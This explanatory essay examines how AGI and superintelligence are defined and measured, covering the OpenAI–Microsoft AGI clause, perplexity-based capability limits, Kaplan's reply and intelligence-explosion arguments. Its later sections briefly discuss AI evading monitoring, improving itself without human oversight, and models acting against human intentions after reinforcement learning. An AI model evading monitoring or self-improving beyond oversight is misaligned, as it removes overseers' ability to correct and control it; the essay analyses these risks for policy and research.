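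One reply is that many uses of the term don't need a threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* A company can describe its ambitions without a threshold, just as a charity can work for "justice" without defining it. But a forecast of AGI, or an announcement that it has been achieved, does need one. Toner imagines three people discussing AGI, one of whom means OpenAI's 2025 model o3 with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third a machine that works exactly like a human brain. If all three predicted AGI by 2030, they would be making different predictions.

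Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the term's vagueness is convenient for technology executives, who can promise endless abundance while avoiding accountability for the money they raise. This fairly describes some recent uses, but not the term's origins. Gubrud used it in a warning about an arms race, and Goertzel adopted it when he needed a title for a book.

### Making it precise

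Others would keep the term and define it better. Meredith Ringel Morris, lead author of DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, told Scientific American that people appreciate it as a practical, empirical definition. The magazine pointed out that the framework doesn't specify which tasks to test, or how many a system must do to count as general. Without those details, two evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same system.

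More precise definitions would not by themselves produce agreement. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that DeepMind's levels, the ten-domain score in *A Definition of AGI* and Chollet's learning efficiency are "three quantities", not three estimates of the same one. Even if each were defined more exactly, "AGI" would still have three different meanings.

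Aguilera Briones suggests choosing a definition by its purpose. A forecaster needs one tied to a measurable trend. A regulator who wants early warning of danger may accept some false alarms, but a contract needs a verdict that independent judges would agree on. These purposes conflict, because a threshold low enough to give early warning could end a contract years too soon.

The best argument for defining AGI precisely is that it turns some disputes about words into questions of fact. The ten-domain score, for example, showed that GPT-5 could not store new memories. But that finding would be just as useful if the test had a different name, so it supports careful measurement more than it supports the term AGI.

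### Dropping it as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that they think the term makes worse:

- People who share the word wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that can't refute anything.
- Technical language hides political and ethical choices.
- Money or luck decides which goals researchers adopt.
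- Developers use a tool's "generality" to put off deciding what it is for.
- Many communities and academic disciplines have no say.

The fifth trap makes testing difficult. Engineers can test a bridge under the loads they expect it to carry, but a system that is supposed to work anywhere has no normal operating conditions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field pursue many specific goals and let more people help choose them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) also criticises definitions of AGI for presenting choices about values as technical matters.

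Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a better definition can avoid some of the traps, as DeepMind's framework does. But they argue that people usually want AGI to be a single goal for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that careful definitions can't remove the hopes and fears now attached to the word. Their evidence that AI research falls into these traps is better than their evidence that the term AGI makes the problem worse. Researchers chase high benchmark scores without mentioning AGI, and they could also claim that a model has "imagination", one of the paper's examples, without using the term. The argument is strongest against making AGI the goal of the whole field, and it gives an individual team little reason not to try to build a machine that can learn any job.

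In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AGI would not be a clear milestone, as the atomic bomb was for the Manhattan Project. A nuclear explosion was unmistakable, and the bomb soon helped to end a war. With AI, no particular level of ability is obviously the important one, and the economic effects depend on how businesses adopt the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers. Businesses and governments would therefore not learn what to do from an announcement of AGI.

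They also find a flaw in each usual kind of definition. Tests of behaviour encourage developers to train for the test, and a system's inner workings are hard to observe. Whether a system meets a definition based on effects, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, depends on the world as well as the machine. For example, an AI can't outperform medical researchers if nobody lets it run large experiments on people.

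The main reply is that some effects might come before the rest of the economy changes. An AI that could do AI research would be useful at once to the company that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a system might speed up progress enormously, and they want early warning of it. But they point out that a system could be an AGI without being close to improving itself, or the other way round. If so, governments should watch for the ability to self-improve, whether or not anyone calls the system an AGI.

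### Replacing it

"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a similar standard in 2025. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, he dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test was whether the world economy grew at 10%. Terms defined by effects describe what most people care about, but we can apply them with confidence only after the effects appear. A bad law or a recession could also delay those effects without changing the AI itself.

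Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". He describes it by its skills, such as proving unsolved theorems, and by the actions it can take, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the actions concern power, which people can choose not to give a machine. The distinction is important, but directing an experiment well is also a skill, and evaluators could test it in a simulated laboratory without giving the system a real one.

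Toner would have speakers name the specific change they mean. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as people, AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips, and AI with moral status. These could arrive years apart and in almost any order. LeCun and his colleagues' term, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", departs less from "AGI" because it is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI.

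In February 2026, AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio said that AI might already have dangerous capabilities despite being weak in other ways, and called for careful scientific evaluation of both capabilities and risks (Rediff, *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'*). He had co-written *A Definition of AGI* four months earlier. The two positions are compatible, because a measure of the breadth of an AI's abilities can be informative even if it doesn't reliably warn of danger.

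The new terms would need definitions too. For example, people could disagree about whether "fully automated" research includes choosing the projects. But that disagreement is much smaller than one over whether AGI requires consciousness, and whoever uses the term can settle it in a sentence.

### What kind of term it is

A natural kind is a category that exists whether or not anyone names it, as gold does. AGI would be a natural kind if some mechanism made any system that had it generally capable. A system that acquired the mechanism should then improve at many unrelated tasks, including ones its developers had ignored, and get worse at all of them if it lost the mechanism. Agüera y Arcas's claim that mastering language brings a much broader range of abilities is close to this idea. But GPT-5 was excellent at language and still could not store new memories, so mastering language doesn't bring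 every ability that people associate with general intelligence.

Some categories are clusters of properties that tend to occur together, although none of them is essential. The common cold is one, because many different viruses cause roughly the same symptoms. In people, wide-ranging ability usually comes with the ability to keep learning and to work alone for months, so one term can cover them all. If these properties also appeared together in machines of different designs, even when developers had aimed at only some of them, that would be evidence of a similar cluster. So far, language models have gained breadth and a good deal of autonomy without much continued learning. If developers solved continued learning and the other gaps closed too, "AGI" could become a useful description again, and Toner's objection would be much weaker.

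The term AGI could also refer to a threshold set by definition, in which case evidence can only show whether the threshold is useful. For it to be useful, independent judges should agree on which systems meet it, and those systems should differ from the rest in some way that matters to the people using the term.

The last possibility is that AGI is what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. His examples came from politics, art and morality, where people argue endlessly over the proper use of a word because to apply it is partly to praise something. Aguilera Briones claims only that AGI partly meets Gallie's conditions, one of which is that the rivals recognise a shared example. Even a partial fit leads to the prediction that more evidence about what machines can do won't end the disagreement.

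The dispute over GPT-6 Astra fits that prediction, but ambiguity could also explain it. One test would be to give each side its own term, such as "broad AI" for Agüera y Arcas's meaning and "human-complete AI" for Legg's. If the term were only ambiguous, the argument would stop. If people kept arguing over which system deserved the name "AGI", the name itself must be worth something to them, as it was once worth billions of dollars to two companies.

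### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny that it had been achieved.

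The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as the work-based definition in OpenAI's charter. A 2025 OpenAI filing in the same lawsuit described AGI more loosely, as AI "with the ability to outperform humans".

The charter's definition leaves much open to dispute. According to The Information, a later agreement, from 2023, added a criterion that is easier to measure. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this criterion as adding to the work-based definition rather than replacing it.

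The $100 billion figure makes more sense as protection for investors than as a measure of intelligence. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion for an investment of about $13 billion. With a $100 billion threshold, Microsoft would probably have kept its rights until OpenAI could pay it roughly that much. Profits also depend on competition. If several companies sold equally capable systems, they might all have to keep their prices low, and none of the systems would pass the test, however intelligent they were.

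The threshold also left open who would decide whether OpenAI's systems had "the ability" to earn profits they had not yet earned. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods upon verification or after 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would now continue through 2032, even after AGI. The announcement did not specify who would choose the experts or what test they would apply.

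In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said their definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. On 27 April, they replaced the arrangement. Under the new terms, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. The panel had never confirmed an AGI, since that would have ended the revenue share.

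Over seven years, the companies replaced a description of what a machine could do with a sum of money, then a panel, and finally dates and a cap. The dates and the cap are the easiest to check, but they have nothing to do with intelligence. This history suggests that when a lot of money depends on a definition, the parties will look for something they can verify, even if it poorly measures what the word originally meant. It doesn't prove that a workable definition is impossible, because the companies may have had other reasons for the last change. The new terms also let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

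Aguilera Briones argues that a financial interest doesn't make someone's definition wrong, but that a public standard also needs independent certification and clear rules for who may change it. The October panel was a step towards independent certification. The clause was gone by September 2026, when Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Under the old terms, a formal declaration of AGI could have started a dispute worth billions, but by then using the phrase committed OpenAI to very little.

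Some money may still depend on the term. The Daily Star cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* confirms that a public offering can trigger further payments. The filings also mention a second trigger, but its definition is blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether it is AGI.

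### AGI in law

Governments use the term in policy documents, including Britain's National AI Strategy. Scientific American quotes Mitchell's warning that different definitions could change how such policies apply. Pei Wang told the magazine that no regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI.

Two of the best-known laws on advanced AI do not define AGI. The European Union's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition does not compare models to humans. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

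A company can calculate roughly how much computation it used, so these thresholds are much easier to apply than a test for AGI. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, new models below the threshold can be more capable than older models above it, so lawmakers will have to keep revising the threshold.

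## What superintelligence would mean

Lawmakers can regulate advanced AI without defining AGI. But in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. Such limits, like the usual definitions of superintelligence, require some way to tell how far ahead of people a machine is.

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the best-known early definition in 1965. He called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers used "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance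 of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

Good's wording is the strictest, because a machine would not qualify if any person could match it at even one intellectual activity. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions. Chalmers specifies how far a superintelligence must exceed humans, but only by comparison with another gap that nobody has measured.

### Speed, collective and quality

Speed superintelligence, one of three forms Bostrom describes, can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is a computer simulation of a brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

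A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general domains. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times the Earth's population. If one person in 10 billion has Einstein's ability, that planet would have about 700,000 such people alive at once.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. This is the hardest form to illustrate, so Bostrom compares people with other animals. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had made a similar comparison in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight. If it wouldn't, minds can differ in more than speed. Adding more minds may not make up for that difference either. For example, a thousand chess beginners voting on each move will not beat a grandmaster.

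### Ranking minds

Suppose we score two systems out of ten in mathematics, writing and planning. The first scores 9, 9 and 2, and the second scores 5 in all three. Which system has the higher weighted average depends on the weights. The first is ahead only if planning has less than 4/7 of the total weight.

We can rank two systems without choosing weights if one does at least as well in every domain and better in at least one. A system with scores of 9, 9 and 6 beats one that scores 6 in all three domains, whatever positive weights we use. But this kind of lead is rare between systems with different strengths. If each system is equally likely to lead in each domain, results in different domains are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of the two leads in all three domains is 1 in 4. With ten domains, it is 1 in 512.

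Good's definition avoids the problem of how to weight different abilities, since a machine that surpasses everyone at everything ranks above them on any weighting. In this respect superintelligence is a clearer idea than AGI. Bostrom's definition is more vulnerable to the problem because it allows exceptions. A machine might surpass everyone in 98 domains out of 100 but be unable to remember yesterday, and whether it qualified would depend on whether memory was one of the permitted exceptions. Even if two machines both met Good's definition, there might be no definite answer to which was more intelligent.

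### Measuring the distance

To say that one mind is "far beyond" another, we need a scale with meaningful distances as well as an order. Celsius is such a scale, because the step from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the step from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water. Measured from absolute zero, 20°C is only about 3.5% hotter. To say that one mind is "twice as intelligent" as another, we would need a scale with both equal steps and a true zero.

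IQ has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 150 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 75. Its steps are equal only because test designers chose to fit people's ranks to a bell curve, and there are no ranks to fit above the human range. An IQ of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, which is roughly nine times the number of people alive. Bostrom remarks that if we learned that a machine had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. Epoch AI reports distances between AI models, but the relative sizes of those distances depend on the curve in its formula.

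Some single domains have meaningful scales. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Speed has a true zero, so "10,000 times as fast" makes sense. But nobody knows how to convert points of chess into points of mathematics, so scales for single domains can't be combined into a scale of intelligence.

### Ceilings on ability

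In noughts and crosses, a child who knows the right strategy can draw every game against any opponent, including a superintelligence. Taken literally, Good's definition is therefore impossible to satisfy, because no machine could far surpass the child at this game. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem because it allows exceptions, and noughts and crosses can be one of them.

Chaotic systems, such as the weather, limit prediction in a more important way, because small errors in them grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless when the error has grown a thousandfold, the forecast is useful for about 20 days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would add only another 20 days, and better reasoning can't replace missing measurements. The real limit may be tighter. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in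 the smallest details grow fastest, so no improvement in measurement short of perfection could extend forecasts beyond a few weeks.

The main reply is that a ceiling only matters if people are already near it. Chess has one too, because nobody can do better than perfect play, but computers have shown that the best human players were far below it. Nobody knows how far below the ceiling people are at designing drugs or running a company.

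A more intelligent planner might also find a way around a limit. For example, someone who can't forecast next month's frost can still protect their plants by building a greenhouse. In the 1980s, NASA engineers sent an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet using very little fuel, because its path was chaotic and small pushes could change it greatly.

When people already score close to the maximum on a task, whether a machine "greatly exceeds" them depends on how the gap is measured. If people get 95% of answers right and a machine gets 99.9%, the machine scores only 4.9 percentage points higher but makes one fiftieth as many mistakes. That difference hardly matters for labelling holiday photographs but would matter enormously for landing aircraft.

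### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that anything could be superior to people in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. With enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other physical system can.
2. The brain is a universal computer, and people can use it to create explanations on any subject.
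3. So a person with enough time and memory could understand anything that a machine could.
4. People can get more speed and memory from tools, such as paper and computers.
5. So no machine could understand something that is beyond people in principle.

Deutsch thinks that believing some explanations are forever beyond us is much like believing in the supernatural. He has some evidence for the second premise, because people have worked out quantum theory. But past successes can't settle the matter, since they don't include any explanations that people were unable to grasp. Supposing that one species has limits also doesn't require anything supernatural, since dogs can't understand eclipses even though eclipses can be explained.

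Another reply is that minds can differ in method as well as in speed and memory. Suppose two computers have to find a number between one and a million by asking yes-or-no questions. One tries each number in turn, which takes about 500,000 questions on average. The other halves the range each time and needs 20. Even if the first computer were a thousand times as fast, it would usually take longer. Deutsch could answer that people can learn better methods. They can learn halving, which takes one sentence to explain, but a machine's method might consist of billions of small adjustments in a neural network, which nobody could reduce to a rule and learn.

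Deutsch's argument would at most rule out quality superintelligence, and the other two forms could matter just as much in practice. If a machine did a century of research in a few days, people might be able to understand all of it in principle and still never catch up.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians got an unusual test of these ideas in late 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The day after the announcement, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with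 several checking programs.

The proof doesn't amount to superintelligence under any of the three definitions, since they all require much more than mathematics. It is harder to say whether it shows superhuman ability in mathematics. Nobody had solved the problem in 167 years, but the first proof of any famous conjecture succeeds where all earlier attempts failed, and we don't usually call the people who find such proofs superhuman. Claude also shares the credit with Alpöge, who guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, while Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

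The proof's size suggests superhuman speed. Williams thinks it is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. We can't tell from its length whether Claude is also smarter in Bostrom's sense of quality. A person spending ten seconds on each line could read the whole proof in about 24 working years, so someone could follow every step within a career, as Deutsch would expect.

A person can follow every step of a proof without understanding why the theorem is true. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". If Claude had an explanation that no human could grasp, that would count against Deutsch's view. But Claude may have no such explanation, and people may find a short one later. The proof is strong evidence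 that a person working with AI can prove things no one else could, but superhuman ability across mathematics would also include explaining the results.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Ten days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already argued on 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), that developers should compare models by their perplexity.

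Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and there are N tokens, then:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Its perplexity is 4, meaning it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

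Good prediction also lets a program store text in less space, because it can use short codes for the tokens it expects. Pachocki therefore describes language models as compressors. He thinks compression tracks general intelligence because surprising new abilities have mostly come from better compression. This fits Agüera y Arcas's point that predicting text well takes much more than grammar. For example, to reliably predict the last line of a long sum, a model has to be able to add.

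overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of Pachocki's figures, which are for the loss, or "log-perplexity". GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematical model, and would reach about 50% in the new range.

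Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

Perplexity has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). It also has a true zero and equal steps, but the steps measure prediction, and nobody knows how much intelligence a fall of 0.1 represents. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

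Perplexity also has no useful human level. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) shows that a model with lower perplexity can write for longer before a judge can tell its text from a person's, so perplexity measures how close a model's text is to what people write. But Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than people at predicting the next token. AI passed the human level on this scale years before it could do most human work, so perplexity can't be used to measure how far a model exceeds people in general.

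*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) points out that a lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more right answers. Suppose one model gives the right answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of 51%. It gets every question right, and its perplexity is 1.96. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten and 10% on the tenth. It gets one question in ten wrong, but its perplexity is lower, at 1.27.

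### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most important is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It takes no account of the later stage, reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. The table takes its figures from 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*

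| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly.

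Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a company could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His third is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its training tasks contributed to recent incidents.

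Companies' figures are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, that is the difference between GPT-3.5 and a model that makes mathematical breakthroughs. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring the loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix this, but each company currently uses its own data. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan thinks only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

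### What a limit on superintelligence needs

Kaplan's main objection also depends on a scale. Perplexity ranks GPT-4.5 above o3, and Anthropic's index does the reverse. To say that perplexity's order is wrong, we have to trust the index, whose results depend on which tests go into it. We have good reason to trust it more for this purpose, because it tests finished models, whose abilities are what people worry about. But neither measure is a neutral scale of intelligence that we could use to correct the other.

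To set a single limit, developers need only be able to rank AI systems and agree on a level not to exceed. Setting a series of limits at equal steps above the human level would also need a scale on which distances are meaningful and the human level is marked. Neither perplexity nor the index has both. Altman and Brockman's aim of limiting AI "relative to people" is therefore harder to put into practice than Pachocki's proposal for a first limit.

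Companies could instead set a separate limit for each ability, so no one would have to weigh a 9 in mathematics against a 2 in planning. Kaplan's proposal partly does this. To avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, he would track pretraining loss, as well as a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A model that was superhuman at proving theorems but easy to monitor might then stay within the limits, while a less capable model that had learned to hide what it was doing would not.

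## What AI risk arguments assume about intelligence

Proposals to limit AI depend on arguments that people could lose control of a very intelligent machine. The best-known argument, which Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed, is about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. They argue that AI could quickly become superintelligent, that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, and that it would have the power to pursue that goal against our wishes. "Intelligence" may not mean the same thing in all three claims.

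### The intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

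By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine, because one that was superhuman at everything except designing machines would not count as ultraintelligent. For an intelligence explosion, each new machine must also be able to design a better one, and the gains must not shrink too quickly.

Good's argument needs a premise that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design should be at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design.

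Suppose the first machine scores 10 points above its human designers, and each later gain is 0.8 times the one before. The gains are 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on, and their total approaches 10 / (1 − 0.8), or 50 points. If each gain is instead at least as large as the one before, the total grows without limit.

| Ratio of each gain to the last | Total after 10 generations | Total after 50 generations | Limit |
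|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | None |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | None |

Gains can also shrink without the total having a limit. If each generation's gain were 10 points divided by the generation's number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total would eventually pass any level, but reaching 100 points would take more than 12,000 generations. Chalmers considers a faster decline, in which a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

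The process could still be dangerous even if it has a limit. With a ratio of 0.8 and a new generation every week, a system would gain 45 points in ten weeks, and the danger would depend on what 45 points meant. Chalmers admits that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he restricts it to scales that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence. There is no agreed scale with meaningful distances above the human level, so nobody can yet measure whether the ratio for intelligence as a whole is above or below 1.

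### An explosion without general intelligence

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He wrote that Turing had only slightly more design ability than an average person, but that this was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. In his view, many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such systems. He adds that a single case from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the pattern would last through many generations of machines.

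The first objection is right about the example, but Chalmers had already described a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. That version requires an ability, G, perhaps programming, that lets a system create systems with proportionately more of G. It also requires that some other ability we care about, H, rises when G rises enough. H could be scientific reasoning or skill at war.

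If each generation had 1.1 times as much of G as the last, G would be more than 100 times its original level after 49 generations. This growth doesn't require a general factor. But if skill at programming AI rose a hundredfold while skill at science or politics hardly changed, the explosion would be in programming alone. We can't infer from correlations between human abilities whether H would rise with G in machines.

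Chalmers replies that G might correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H, even if it does not correlate with H itself. A superhuman programmer with no talent for chemistry might still write an excellent chemistry program. This is plausible when the programmer can easily check the results, but less plausible for abilities such as political judgment.

### Why growth might slow down

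Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines could approach the human level. He objects mainly to assumptions about how intelligence would grow. He argues that the claim that it would increase by several orders of magnitude is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years.

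One writer compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, in today's money, led to more than 40 approved drugs in America, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. Replacing human researchers with machines would not make the remaining discoveries any easier.

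Bottlenecks are another problem. If AI did nine tenths of the work of research instantly but the other tenth took as long as before, research would be only ten times as fast. The remaining tenth might be building chip factories or waiting for experiments to finish. Physical limits also matter, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computation have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and several other areas. But a steady rise in chess rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, so whether computers' skill at chess has grown linearly or exponentially depends on the scale used. This weakens the chess example, and Chalmers faces the same difficulty.

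François Chollet's 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion also makes arguments that do not rely on the no-free-lunch theorem. Chollet claimed that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, and that most people with extremely high IQs achieve nothing extraordinary. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools. Yet it has advanced at a roughly steady rate even as the number of scientists has grown enormously.

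Yudkowsky answered that differences between brains can matter a great deal, since a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't become a scientist. Scientists' tools have improved, but their brains have stayed much the same, so we can't infer from the history of science what would happen if the researchers themselves kept getting better. This is a good answer to the historical argument, but Chollet's point about environments still bears on how fast progress could be, because an AI researcher would also need chips, data and time for experiments.

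Other philosophers defend a more modest version of the hypothesis. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of Forethought Research co-wrote, distinguishes a strong form from a weak one and argues that the weak form is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that AI could improve itself enough in a short time to affect safety. In the worked example, this modest version requires only that the total be large enough to matter and arrive before people can respond, which doesn't take a ratio of 1.

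*Rebooting the singularity* also uses evidence on how much extra research improves software. If software does the research, and doubling the total research effort more than doubles the software's quality, progress can speed up. One estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 0.82 to 2.42 doublings of quality per doubling of effort, so the true figure could be above or below 1.

Another uncertainty is how much copies of one AI researcher would add. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the copies would share every blind spot. Davidson's co-author replied that copies could retrain and develop different ideas, while a company that hired thousands of human engineers would have to accept less and less talented ones. Both points seem right, and their relative importance probably depends on the work. A thousand copies could easily divide up a long list of experiments, but they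 might all overlook the same design mistake.

### Evidence from AI research

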